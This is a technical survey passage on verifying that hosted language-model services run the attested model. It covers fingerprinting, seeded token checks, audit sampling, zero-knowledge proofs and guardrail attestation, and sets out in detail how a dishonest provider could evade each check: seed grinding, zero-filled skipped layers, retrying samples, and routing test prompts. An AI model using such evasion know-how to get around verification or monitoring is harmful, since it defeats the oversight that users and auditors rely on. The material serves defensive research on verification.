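Thinking Machines Lab also built kernels that add numbers in the same order regardless of how many requests the server is processing. With the same model, software and type of chip, every run then gives identical results. The verifier can regenerate the clinic's note once and treat any difference as evidence of a fault.

This would suit the clinic well, because one rerun would be enough to check a response. But the provider would have to adopt the kernels, and the verifier would need matching hardware and software. Karvonen and colleagues expect verifiers will still need to tolerate small differences, because services use several types of GPU and often write their own kernels.

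### Comparing activations

The provider could also send some of the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing each token. The verifier feeds the note and the provider's reply through its own copy of the model and compares the activations at each position. Because the verifier uses the provider's tokens instead of generating its own, an early difference can't change the rest of the text. It can also process all the positions at once, which Karvonen and colleagues say is typically three to five times faster than generating the reply.

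The provider sends a compact fingerprint of the activations, because sending all of them would take far too much data. TOPLOC, which Ong and colleagues published in 2025, encodes the positions and values of the 128 largest activations in the final layer as a polynomial. This takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, according to *VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025). TOPLOC accepts numerical differences up to a fixed threshold, but Karvonen and colleagues found that one threshold for all models was too coarse to detect minor changes such as rounded weights.

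Their own version, Activation-DiFR, multiplies the activations by a random matrix that both parties generate from a shared seed. This compresses thousands of numbers to as few as two while roughly preserving the distances between sets of activations. The verifier measures the distance between the provider's compressed numbers and its own. In a test on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, four tokens were enough to distinguish the original from a version with weights rounded to 4 bits.

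SVIP, another design from 2024, trains a separate model to recognise suspicious activations. In *TensorCommitments*, Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026) compared SVIP with their own rival system. They measured a checking time of 5.6 milliseconds for SVIP but a detection rate of only 67 per cent, and training the extra model took 261 minutes.

Karvonen and colleagues point out a more basic weakness of fingerprints. A matching fingerprint shows that the right model processed the text, but not that it wrote the text. The provider could have a cheaper model write the answer "bronchitis", run that answer through the attested model and send the resulting fingerprint, which would match. Karvonen and colleagues argue that the provider would have no incentive to cheat this way, because it would still have to pay to run the better model. But the provider can process a finished text in one pass, as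 the verifier does, so it might still save money on long replies.

### Comparing tokens under a shared seed

Token-DiFR, the main method in the same paper, checks the choice of tokens as well. It needs no data beyond the reply, provided that both parties know the seed. Many serving programs choose a token by adding a random number to each logit and taking the highest total:

score of token i = ℓᵢ + T · gᵢ.

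Here ℓᵢ is the logit, T is the temperature (which controls how random the choice is), and gᵢ is a random number derived from the seed. If the gᵢ follow the Gumbel distribution, this rule selects each token with exactly the probability the model assigned it.

The verifier uses the same seed, so it gets the same random numbers. It works out which token it would have chosen and computes

margin = score of the verifier's token − score of the provider's token.

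Suppose the logits are 1.4 for pneumonia and 1.0 for bronchitis, which correspond to probabilities of about 60 and 40 per cent. At a temperature of 1, the seed adds 0.3 to pneumonia and 0.71 to bronchitis, giving scores of 1.70 and 1.71, so the verifier would choose bronchitis. If the provider returned pneumonia, the margin would be only 0.01, which a rounding difference could explain. If the seed had instead added 0.9 to bronchitis, the margin would be 0.2. In honest runs of Llama-3.1-8B on matching hardware, only about one token in a thousand had a margin above 0.12.

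When the two parties choose the same token, the margin is zero. This happened for more than 98 per cent of tokens in honest runs, so one short reply provides little evidence. The verifier therefore caps very large margins, averages the margins over many tokens, and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold set from honest runs.

Karvonen and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B with 2,000 chat prompts and replies of up to 512 tokens. For the honest runs, they varied the type and number of GPUs and the serving software. They then introduced one fault at a time:

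- weights rounded to 4 bits;
- an 8-bit cache, which stores the model's intermediate results for earlier tokens less precisely;
- a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0;
- the wrong seed;
- a bug that picked 1 per cent of tokens at random from the model's top 2 or top 32.

The table gives detection scores for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models. The scores cover only thresholds that would flag fewer than 1 per cent of honest batches. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

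| Fault | 100 tokens | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 3,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 4-bit weights | 0.792 | 0.977 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 8-bit cache | 0.537 | 0.587 | 0.718 | 0.930 | 1.000 |
| Temperature 1.1 | 0.499 | 0.498 | 0.498 | 0.498 | 0.498 |

The paper's main claim for 4-bit weights is a score above 0.999 within 300 tokens, but that score includes thresholds that cause more false alarms. The temperature fault went undetected here because the honest runs came from two types of GPU and varied too much. When the verifier used the same hardware and software as the provider, it could detect even this fault with a few thousand tokens.

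If the clinic's codes are three tokens long, 1,000 tokens correspond to about 330 patients. The real number might be higher, because a model probably assigns a higher probability to its top token in a diagnosis code than in a chat, so the two versions would produce the same token more often.

The verifier also has to decide which differences to treat as legitimate. Karvonen and colleagues ran Qwen3-30B-A3B correctly with Hugging Face's software and measured an average margin of 0.06. The reference software with 4-bit weights gave 0.05, so the correct run looked slightly worse than the faulty one. They left the Hugging Face runs out of their main results for this model and concluded that users must decide how much variation to accept.

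They ran into a similar problem in November 2025, when they tested five commercial services offering Llama-3.1-8B. Two had scores consistent with the precision they advertised, and the other three differed more from the reference. At least two of those three were using an older prompt template, which probably explains much of the difference. Those two services may not have changed the weights or made the answers worse.

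For these tests, the researchers set the temperature to zero, which makes the seed irrelevant. A dishonest provider could pass them by using the correct model only for requests at temperature zero. To check ordinary requests, the verifier needs a seed that it can set or at least learn, such as one derived from the clinic's nonce.

### How many responses to check

Rerunning every response would be expensive, so a verifier would normally check a random sample. Suppose a fraction p of responses did not come from the promised computation. A randomly chosen response is genuine with probability 1 − p, and k of them are all genuine with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of catching at least one bad response is therefore

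1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If 1 per cent of responses are bad and the verifier checks 300 at random, the chance of finding at least one bad response is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. That chance is about the same whether the service produces ten thousand responses or ten million. But if only 0.1 per cent are bad, the verifier needs about 3,000 checks for the same chance.

This calculation assumes that every check is correct. If honest responses fail 1 per cent of checks because of numerical differences, a completely honest provider also has a 95 per cent chance of at least one failure in 300. The verifier would then have to compare the number of failures with the number it expected. Token-DiFR's 1 per cent false-alarm limit applies to whole batches of tokens, so its results can't be used directly in the formula as checks on single diagnosis codes.

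The provider must also commit to its records before it knows which responses the verifier will check. Otherwise, it could use the cheap model for everyone and invent a record for each response being checked. It could, for instance, search for a seed that makes the attested model give the cheap model's answer.

A Merkle tree lets the provider commit to many records at once. The provider hashes each record, hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash, the root, remains. The verifier chooses its random sample only after the provider publishes the root. For a million records, the provider needs to send about 20 hashes to prove that a particular record was among them. Each record should contain commitments to the hidden prompt, the settings and the seed, because a provider could otherwise change any of these afterwards.

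### Checking parts of one response

Baser and colleagues apply the same idea to the calculations within a single response. Their system, TensorCommitments, works in four steps:

1. The provider runs the model and commits to its activations with one short value.
2. The verifier chooses some layers and some entries within them.
3. The provider reveals the numbers that went into each chosen entry, with proofs that they match the commitment.
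4. The verifier recomputes each entry from the published weights and accepts small numerical differences.

The verifier no longer needs a GPU or a full rerun. For LLaMA2-13B, checking took 12 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, while TOPLOC's verifier took 81 milliseconds and used 71 gigabytes of GPU memory. The provider's extra work added about 99 milliseconds to a 10-second run, an increase of roughly 1 per cent.

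Suppose the verifier selects a faulty layer with probability q, a fraction ρ of that layer's entries is wrong, and the verifier checks k entries. The chance of detection is then at least

q × [1 − (1 − ρ)ᵏ].

With q = 30 per cent, ρ = 5 per cent and k = 100, the part in brackets is 99.4 per cent, but the overall chance is only about 30 per cent. Checking more entries would barely help, because the verifier usually picks a different layer.

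Baser and colleagues therefore give priority to layers whose faults are most likely to change the output. A provider that knew this rule could tamper with the other layers and never be caught, so they add some random selection. In a test with fully random selection, about 11 per cent of attacks changed the output without detection. When the verifier always chose the priority layers, about 4 per cent did, although the provider could then make any number of changes that did not affect the output.

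Overall, TensorCommitments detected 96 per cent of attacks and TOPLOC detected 83 per cent. But Baser and colleagues designed some of these attacks to leave the final layer almost unchanged, and TOPLOC checks only that layer. On the attacks from the TOPLOC paper, the two did about equally well. TensorCommitments also requires a one-time setup that uses secret numbers, and anyone who kept them could break the commitments.

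### Who could run the check?

All these methods require the verifier to have the weights and the context, and Token-DiFR normally needs the seed too. The clinic has none of these for a closed model, except for the part of the context that it wrote itself. It could ask the provider to rerun its own responses, which would help an honest provider find bugs, but the clinic would again have to take the provider's word for the result. (A cryptographic proof could let the clinic check a closed model without seeing its weights.)

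An outside auditor could run the check if the provider trusted it with the weights and the clinic trusted it with the patients' notes. Wang and colleagues divide this trust among many parties in VeriLLM, a design for networks in which strangers rent out their computers to run open models. One computer answers a request. Several others, chosen at random, run the prompt and the answer through the model in a single pass and compare the activations.

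A checker could approve everything without running the model. VeriLLM therefore makes each checker commit to its own activations before it learns which ones it must reveal. If the revealed activations differ too much from those of the computer that produced the response, the checker loses a deposit.

A random group of checkers can have a dishonest majority even when most checkers are honest. If 40 per cent of a large pool is dishonest, a randomly chosen group of five will have a dishonest majority about 32 per cent of the time. VeriLLM allows the computer that produced the response to appeal once to a newly chosen group, and sets rewards and penalties so that only honest participants should expect to gain by appealing. This still relies on most of the pool being honest.

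Wang and colleagues put the cost of a check at about 1 per cent of the cost of the original response. They calculate the ratio as

prompt length / (prompt length + reply length),

which gives 1 per cent only if the reply is 99 times as long as the prompt. For a 600-token note and a three-token code, the same formula gives 99.5 per cent. The clinic's provider spends almost all its effort reading the note, and the checker has to read it too.

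Two parties that distrust each other may not agree on any auditor. A provider might refuse to give its weights to a regulator, and the regulator might refuse to accept a rerun on the provider's machines. Researchers studying how rival governments could verify an agreement on AI have proposed a small group of computers that both sides accept. Both sides could inspect the machines or each supply some of them, and guard them together. The provider would load its weights and the committed records, and the machines would rerun a random sample and release only the verdict.

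The group of machines could be small, since 300 responses out of a million is 0.03 per cent of the work. Its hardware should ideally match the provider's, because differences between GPUs can hide small faults. The two sides would still have to make sure that the machines don't leak the weights or approve every response, but they would have far fewer machines to examine than if they had to inspect the provider's whole data centre.

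### Tests that see only the replies

Even if the provider doesn't cooperate, the clinic can send prompts and study the answers. Cai and colleagues tested several ways of doing this, mainly to see whether they could detect that a provider had rounded a model's weights to 8 bits.

They trained programs to tell the original models' text from the rounded models' text. Accuracy ranged from 48.7 to 51.7 per cent, about the same as guessing. Earlier researchers had reached about 98 per cent with the same kind of program when the texts came from entirely different models. Asking a model to identify itself worked no better. It usually named the right family but almost never the right size or precision, and a hidden instruction could make it give another name.

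Benchmark scores were also too similar to tell the models apart. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, Llama-3-70B scored 78.2 per cent and its 8-bit version 77.8. A provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the correct model.

A more sensitive method compares two large collections of replies to test whether they could have come from the same source. Cai and colleagues used a version by Gao and colleagues that counts how often two replies have the same token in the same position. It detected some 8-bit models when the provider used them for every request. When only 20 per cent of replies came from the 8-bit model, the test raised an alarm about 5 per cent of the time, the same rate the researchers had allowed for false alarms on honest services.

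Some services also report each token's probability, which gives a much clearer signal. But the provider decides whether to publish these probabilities, and they vary slightly between machines even when the provider reports them honestly.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends ordinary-looking prompts only once each, so that the provider is less likely to notice the test. For each prompt, the tester also generates 100 replies with a trusted local copy of the model. The local copy ranks every token in a reply by how probable it was, and the average logarithm of these ranks is the reply's score.

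The tester then finds where the service's reply falls among the 100 local ones. If its score is higher than 37 of them, its position is 0.37. If the service runs the same model, these positions should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. To measure how uneven they are, the tester sorts the n positions as r₁ to rₙ and computes

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ)².

A large value means that the service's replies are systematically more or less typical than the local ones.

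Zhu and colleagues varied the share of replies produced by a rounded model from none to all. The table shows how often each test raised an alarm, averaged over those shares, with the false-alarm rate set at 5 per cent.

| Model | 4-bit, rank test | 4-bit, Gao and colleagues' test | 8-bit, rank test | 8-bit, Gao and colleagues' test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 39% | 21% | 5% | 4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64% | 63% | 13% | 16% |
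| Mistral-7B | 59% | 50% | 5% | 9% |

Neither test could reliably detect 8-bit rounding. The rank test did much better with larger changes, averaging 86 to 90 per cent for hidden prompts that told the model to ignore its safety rules. It also detected models retrained on just 500 examples.

Zhu and colleagues have not tried the test against a provider that knows how it works. Such a provider could use the correct model for the prompts most likely to expose a substitute. The test also needs a local copy of the model, which again rules out closed models. The clinic could instead use a method that needs only text to compare saved replies from one month with the next month's. That might reveal a change, but it would not show that the service had run the attested model in either month.

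An alarm can occur even when the provider has not changed the model. When Zhu and colleagues tested Mistral-7B on a Hugging Face service, Gao and colleagues' method raised an alarm every time. The service was leaving out a space at the start of each reply, which shifted every character by one place. Restoring the space cut the alarm rate to 21 per cent.

Even a correct result describes the service as a whole, so it can't attest a single response. A provider whose service fails may be diverting only some requests, so the code for pneumonia may still have come from the attested model. Cai and colleagues' experiment shows that a provider could divert one request in five and still pass, and this patient's note could be one of those diverted.

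## Can a cryptographic proof replace trust in hardware?

The provider could attach a cryptographic proof to each diagnosis code, and the clinic could check it on an ordinary computer against a short public commitment to the weights. The check would not rely on keys from Intel or Nvidia, so a provider that had stolen a signing key from its own server could not use it to forge a proof. The clinic also would not need a copy of the weights, which it would need to rerun the model.

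Trusted hardware can also hide the notes from the provider, which a proof can't do because the provider has to read a note to run the model on it. Recent proof systems also need about 40 to 1,000 times as much computing time to prove a reply as to produce it, while Asad and Grunseid measured performance losses of less than 15 per cent on well-configured confidential GPUs.

### From a model to a set of equations

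The provider first commits to the weights. When the clinic sends a note, the provider runs the model and records the intermediate numbers, called the "trace". It then proves that the trace begins with the note, ends with the diagnosis code, and follows the model's rules at every step.

The proof uses a finite field, here the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 for some prime p. Arithmetic in the field keeps only the remainder after division by p. If p is 101, then 60 + 50 = 9.

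Matrix multiplication consists of sums of products, so it fits this form. For other steps, such as rounding or the exponentials in attention, the provider shows that each input-output pair appears in a fixed table. One layer's output is the next layer's input, so the provider can link all the equations into a single proof.

The verifier can check these equations with little computation because two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points. If the provider writes a matrix as a polynomial, the verifier can test an equation about the whole matrix at one random point. The sumcheck protocol does this for sums of products.

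Suppose a layer multiplies the activations A by the weights B to get C:

A = (1 2; 3 4), B = (5 6; 7 8), C = (19 22; 43 50),

where a semicolon separates the rows. Number the rows and columns 0 and 1. These polynomials then give the right entry for each row and column:

A(x, y) = 1 + 2x + y

B(y, z) = 5 + 2y + z

C(x, z) = 19 + 24x + 3z + 4xz.

For instance, A(1, 0) = 3, the first entry of the second row. The rule for multiplying matrices becomes

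C(x, z) = A(x, 0) · B(0, z) + A(x, 1) · B(1, z),

and it holds for every x and z in the field, including values that are not row or column numbers. With p = 101, the check goes like this:

1. The verifier picks x and z at random, say 2 and 3, and computes C(2, 3) = 100.
2. The provider sends the polynomial g(y) = A(2, y) · B(y, 3) = 40 + 18y + 2y².
3. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 40 + 60 = 100.
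4. The verifier picks y at random, say 4, and checks that g(4) = A(2, 4) · B(4, 3). Both sides are 144, or 43 in this field.

The verifier needs only one value from each of A and B. The provider proves that B(4, 3) matches the committed weights and proves A(2, 4) with another sumcheck on the previous layer. In a zero-knowledge version, the provider also masks these values with random numbers.

If the provider changes the 50 in C to 51, C(2, 3) becomes 106, or 5 in this field, so the provider must send a false g to pass step 3. Two different quadratic polynomials agree at no more than two points, so step 4 exposes the false one with a probability of at least 99/101. The verifier's first random choice also has about a 2 per cent chance of hiding the change. Real systems use a much larger field, which makes both chances of missing the change negligible. If the sum has 4,096 terms instead of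 two, the protocol takes 12 rounds, because each round halves the number of terms.

The provider can compute the verifier's random numbers itself by hashing everything it has sent so far, a technique called Fiat–Shamir. The proof is then a single file that anyone can check later.

Numbers in a finite field wrap around, so in a field of 101 elements a provider could pass off 9 as the sum of 60 and 50. Solberg (2026) explains in *Sable* that this is a serious risk in the small fields that make proofs fast. Some sums in a language model reach about 2³⁰, and his field has only about 2³¹ elements. His system therefore proves limits on the size of each number, so that any equation that holds in the field also holds for ordinary whole numbers.

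### What recent proofs cost

zkLLM, published in 2024, could prove models with up to 13 billion parameters in under fifteen minutes, according to Solberg. For the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) lists a proving time of 388 seconds, a proof of 183 kilobytes and a checking time of 2.4 seconds.

Three systems from late 2026 handle larger models. The first is Sable, Solberg's own system. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) describes the second. The third is FlashProve. Anthropic released it in November with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

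| System | Model | Hardware | Work proved | Proving time | Proof size | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Seal, Then Sample* | Llama-2-70B | CPU server with 2 TB of memory | 5 of 163 parts, up to 8 tokens | 1,259 s | 4.3 MiB | 46 s |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 1 Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 | Whole model, 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | 135 MiB | 19 s |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick (400 billion parameters) | 1 Nvidia H100 | Whole model, 1,024 tokens | About 9 s per request, in batches of 24 | 19 MB | 17 s |

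FlashProve is fast for a model as large as Llama 4 Maverick partly because the model uses only about 17 billion of its parameters for each token. FlashProve still needs about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary serving software, and 94 times as much under the heaviest load tested. The provider must also commit to the weights, which takes 39 minutes, and repeat this after about 16 million requests. An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

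By default, a FlashProve proof covers one generated token, which must be the model's most probable next token. The clinic's three-token code would presumably need three proofs. An optional mode checks every token of a reply against a looser standard. Sable covers the whole reply, including the random choice of tokens and the decision to stop.

Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg calculates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a closed model's weights, so he recommends the current version for open models and for auditors. FlashProve hides the weights but not the model's architecture. Infobae adds that the time taken to produce a proof might reveal something about the weights, a possible leak that Anthropic did not address.

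The proof for Llama-2-70B is small because it covers only five of the 163 parts into which Lim and Yong divide the model's computation. They commit to the values that pass between parts, then prove the two parts that handle the prompt and the answer, plus three chosen at random from the other 161. If the provider got one of those 161 parts wrong, the chance of checking it is 3/161, or 1.9 per cent. Proving every part is possible but takes longer. On TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, proving seven of 47 parts took 277 seconds and proving all of them took 1,256 seconds.

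Running the 70-billion-parameter model also took far longer than proving it, accounting for 97.4 per cent of the total time per request. This implies a run of about 13 hours for a context of at most eight tokens. The commitments rely on secret numbers from a one-time setup. Lim and Yong generated the numbers themselves for testing, but a real service would need a setup in which nobody could keep them.

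With any of these systems, the clinic still has to trust the checking software. FlashProve's designers proved the security of its protocol in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, and wrote a slow verifier in Lean and a fast one in C++. The two verifiers agreed on every test proof. But Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the working code all describe the same protocol. Someone therefore has to compare them by hand, according to Help Net Security.

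### Integer models and floating-point models

All three systems prove the computation of an integer version of the model. Hosted models normally use floating-point numbers, but a proof needs a function with one exact answer, so each system converts the weights and activations to whole numbers and specifies how every step rounds.

The converted model often produces different words from the original. On a standard collection of Wikipedia text, Solberg's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B had the same most probable token as the original at 86.3 per cent of positions. Lim and Yong measured just under 85 per cent for their own conversion. Solberg reports that FlashProve's integer model differed from the 16-bit original at 6.8 per cent of positions in one set of texts and 9.4 per cent in another.

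Small differences add up over a reply. If the two versions independently agreed on each token 93 per cent of the time, only about one 100-token reply in 1,400 would match throughout. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that Anthropic's researchers scored 192 replies from conventional floating-point software and found that none matched the integer model's first choice at every position, although no provider had substituted a different model.

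A provider could solve this by serving the integer model to its customers. The answers need not be worse, since Solberg found that the integer versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and arithmetic. But the clinic's 91 per cent score would also have to come from the integer model, because the floating-point original is a different function.

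If the provider keeps serving the floating-point model, it will sometimes be unable to prove an honest reply. Each failure can also leak information, because whether a proof fails depends on the model's hidden calculations. Even if the proof fails for only one reply in a million, someone who sends about a million requests could learn something.

### Proving the model that customers use

FlashProve-Next is designed to prove the floating-point model as the provider serves it. Song (2026), an independent researcher who did not co-author FlashProve, presents the system in a single-author November preprint, *FlashProve-Next*. The measurements below are Song's own.

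The provider publishes one hash, called the model_id, which commits it to:

- the weights exactly as deployed, including their number formats;
- the model's structure and its tokenizer;
- the hidden prompts and the templates around the user's text;
- the sampling rule and the secret key that generates its random numbers;
- the rules for stopping and for restricting the output;
- the cost of each calculation and the rounding error allowed in it.

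This covers most of what PAL\*M's evidence leaves out. If the provider adds an instruction to prefer the milder diagnosis, it has to publish a new model_id or its proofs will fail. The clinic can't read the prompt, though, so it wouldn't know if that instruction had been there from the start.

While the model runs, the serving software records the arrays of numbers that enter each matrix multiplication and attention step, along with other values that later steps reuse. After the reply, the provider hashes each recorded array with a fresh random string and combines the hashes in a Merkle tree. The step that produces an array and the step that uses it refer to the same entry in the tree, so the provider can't show one value as a layer's output and another as the next layer's input.

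Song's first version of the recording software cut token generation speed by 53 to 85 per cent. A later version reduced overall throughput by 1 to 13 per cent on a 4-billion-parameter model.

### Choosing what to check

The provider proves only a random sample of the recorded calculations. Calculations that take more compute are more likely to be sampled, in proportion to the compute figures that the provider committed to in advance.

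Almost all the work on the clinic's request goes into reading the note. A dishonest provider could use the attested model for that and a cheaper one to write the code, and most samples drawn from the computation as a whole would miss the switch. Song therefore samples three parts of the computation separately: reading the input, generating the reply, and choosing each token.

A provider can pass an activation-fingerprint check by running the attested model on a smaller model's answer. Checking the token choices also prevents this, because the tokens in the reply must follow from the attested model's outputs and the committed sampling rule.

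While testing the system, Song found another way to cheat. Any matrix multiplied by zeros gives zeros, so a provider can skip a layer, record zeros as its inputs and outputs, and pass a check of that multiplication. Skipping half the layers of a small model saved 38 per cent of the computation, but only about 0.01 per cent of the computation counted as wrong.

In response, Song now has each sampled check also cover the steps that produced its inputs, up to three levels back. The effect on this attack is unclear because the paper puts the share of the cost that now counts as wrong at 98.7 per cent in a table but 38 per cent in the text. The lower figure would be too low for the guarantee described below.

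### Allowing for rounding

For each sampled calculation, the provider computes a reference answer inside the proof, using the recorded inputs from its software. It also computes how far an honest machine's result could differ from that answer, and the recorded result must fall within that range. Because each check starts from the recorded inputs, rounding errors do not build up from layer to layer.

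Storing a number v in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, can change it by up to |v|/256. If the exact answer is 200.4, the allowance for storage is about 0.78, so a recorded value of 200 passes and 202 fails. Additions also need an allowance, which depends on the size of the terms. Adding 1,000 and −999 gives 1, but the possible error is proportional to 1,999.

These allowances are useful only for small steps. When Song calculated one for a whole layer of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, it was typically more than 10⁸⁷ times the size of the change the layer makes.

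In tests on two small models, none of 392,928 honest calculations exceeded its allowance. When Song rounded the weights to 4 bits or simulated 8-bit weights, every affected multiplication exceeded its allowance. Tests based only on replies mostly failed to detect the simulated 8-bit weights.

An honest provider has to change a default setting in the PyTorch library, which otherwise stores some partial sums at low precision. The default produced errors up to 39 times the allowance. Changing it and calculating the logits more precisely reduced throughput by 1 to 3 per cent. A provider that kept the default would have honest proofs rejected, but the lower precision would not help it cheat.

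### What 105 samples guarantee

If half the work in one pool is wrong, each sample has a 1/2 chance of missing it, so 105 samples all miss it with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁵. If any sample includes faulty work, the provider cannot produce a valid proof.

But the provider can try again. The samples depend on a hash of its commitments, so it can change a random string, see which samples result, and keep going in private until it gets a convenient set. Song allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts over the lifetime of the service. The chance that any of them succeeds is at most

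2⁶⁴ × 2⁻¹⁰⁵ = 2⁻⁴¹,

or about one in 2 trillion. This holds for each of the three pools, so a proof needs 3 × 105 = 315 samples. Song's overall limit is 2⁻⁴⁰, which leaves room for other failures, such as two inputs with the same hash.

Of the 105 samples, 64 only compensate for the retries. The provider can use fewer in a second mode, where the clinic or an auditor determines the samples by sending a random seed after the provider has committed to its trace. Song then uses 51 samples per pool and allows for 2³⁰ attempts, which gives 2³⁰ × 2⁻⁵¹ = 2⁻²¹, or about one in 2 million.

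The guarantee applies only if at least half the work in some pool is wrong. Song concedes that a provider could get just under half of the committed computation wrong on every response and still pass. The same limit applies to the generated tokens. Song chose this threshold to catch large-scale cheating, such as sending a request to a cheaper model, which makes all the work wrong. Lowering the threshold to 10 per cent would take 2,073 samples and about 6.6 times as much proving work.

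The sampling would still catch many faults below the threshold. If 49 per cent of a pool is wrong, the probability that all 105 samples miss the errors is 0.51¹⁰⁵, or about 2⁻¹⁰², so retrying is hopeless in practice. If 10 per cent is wrong, it rises to about 1 in 64,000. Lim and Yong measured 12.5 milliseconds per retry in a similar attack on their own system, and at that speed 64,000 attempts would take about 13 minutes.

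Small changes to a long reply are harder to catch. Suppose the provider replaces one token in a 1,000-token explanation, perhaps changing "no" to "some" before "sign of pneumonia", and lets the model continue from there. The chance that all 105 sampled token choices miss the change is 0.999¹⁰⁵, or about 90 per cent.

The provider can also influence the diagnosis code without breaking the sampling rule. The random numbers depend partly on a nonce that the provider chooses, so it could try nonces until the model outputs the code for bronchitis instead of pneumonia. Song explicitly excludes this from the guarantee because it saves the provider no computation, but for the clinic it would be one of the more worrying kinds of interference.

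### What FlashProve-Next has demonstrated

Song has produced full proofs of replies from Qwen3-0.6B, a model with about 0.6 billion parameters, and a test version for a model with 4 billion.

| Model | Samples | GPU | Proving time on the GPU | Total time | Proof size | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 315 | RTX 4070 Ti SUPER | 3,752 s | 3,878 s | 150 MB | 12 s |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 153, with an outside seed | RTX 6000D | 450 s | 570 s | 8 MiB | 11 s |
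| Qwen3-4B | 6 | RTX 6000D | 160 s | 273 s | 8 MiB | 7 s |

The 450-second proof provides the second mode's weaker guarantee, so the calculation with 105 samples per pool does not apply to it. The 315-sample proof covered 152 tokens, including a hidden prompt and hidden reasoning, and traced inputs back only one level instead of three.

Song also tried 13 attacks on Qwen3-0.6B, including altered weights, skipped layers and a changed hidden prompt. The verifier rejected all 13 and accepted an honest proof. These tests used only 12 samples per proof, which is enough for such large changes.

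The six samples for Qwen3-4B show that the software can handle the model, but they provide little security. If they were split evenly among the pools, a provider with errors in half of one pool would pass one time in four. For a model with 30 billion parameters, Song proved only one component of the computation. That proof reveals the weights it uses and isn't tied to the recorded run or to the reply the user received.

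The figures for long contexts are estimates. Song expects a proof for Qwen3-0.6B with 4,096 tokens to need 3.3 to 3.5 billion committed values. The 152-token proof in the first row of the table needed 5.25 billion, so the estimate needs testing on a real run.

The mathematics is also incomplete. Song checked many of the arguments in Lean, but not the link between those arguments and the program that builds the proofs. There is no full proof yet that the faster version is zero-knowledge, so a provider with valuable weights would risk leaking information about them by publishing its 8-megabyte proofs.

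Even the faster version takes about 103 times as long as producing the reply. Song suggests that the provider commit to every response but prove only a random 1 per cent, which would keep the total proving time close to the time spent producing replies. The clinic would then receive a proof for about one diagnosis code in a hundred.

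## Can good behaviour be attested, or only the computation?

A proof that a model computed its recommendation correctly is still valid when the model recommends ten times the right dose of a drug. The clinic wants to know how a reply was produced, but also whether the service behaves well, for instance by keeping patients' notes private and treating similar patients alike.

Because no program can test "behaves well" directly, someone first has to replace it with a condition that a program can check. The provider can then offer evidence that the condition held. The evidence needed depends on how much of the service's activity the condition covers.

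| Condition covers | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| One response | A named safety filter checked this reply | A record of that response |
| One whole run | The system made no unapproved tool call during this task | A complete record of the run, in order |
| Many runs | Error rates are equal across groups of patients | Every record, or a random sample of all of them |

### Which rules a monitor can enforce

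In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider asked which rules a monitor can enforce by watching a program and stopping it just before it breaks one. He found three requirements for such a rule. The monitor must be able to judge each run without looking at other runs. A run that breaks the rule must do so at a definite step, and the program must not be able to undo the violation later.

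"Never email a patient's note" meets all three. "Answer every note eventually" does not, because the answer could still come no matter how long the clinic has waited. Changing the rule to "answer every note within a minute" solves this, since the breach then happens at a definite time.

Equal treatment does not meet the requirement that each run can be judged separately. Suppose clinics also use the hosted model to decide which patients qualify for a scan, and it refuses one to a Portuguese-speaking patient. That refusal could come from a service that approves 60 per cent of patients in every language, or from one that approves 60 per cent of English speakers and 40 per cent of Portuguese speakers. The record of the refusal would be the same in both cases.

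Clarkson and Schneider made this distinction precise in *Hyperproperties* (2010). Let T be the set of all runs a system can produce. An ordinary property P is a set of acceptable runs, and the system has the property if each of its runs is acceptable:

T ⊆ P.

A hyperproperty H is a collection of acceptable sets of runs, and the system has it if its whole set of runs is in the collection:

T ∈ H.

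A limit on average response time is a hyperproperty, because one slow reply is acceptable if enough of the others are fast. A requirement for equal approval rates is also a hyperproperty, because whether one decision is acceptable depends on the others.

Even if an auditor treats the service's entire history as one long run, a monitor can't enforce equal rates. A gap between two groups after 100 decisions may have closed by the thousandth, so there is no definite step at which to stop the program. Someone has to judge the decisions together afterwards, and needs to know that none are missing.

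### One response: did the filter run?

Many developers say that a safety filter, or "guardrail", checks what their AI agent does. (An agent is a language model that can use tools, such as web search or email.) Users can't see whether the filter runs, and developers rarely want to publish the rest of the agent. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, propose a way to prove that the filter ran without revealing the agent:

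1. The developer loads an open-source program containing the filter into a TEE, which measures it.
2. The program loads the developer's private agent. The measurement does not cover this part.
3. When a user sends a message, the program runs the agent and applies the filter.
4. The TEE signs the program's measurement together with a hash of the message and the reply.
5. The user computes the expected measurement from the published code, hashes the message and the reply, and checks the signature.

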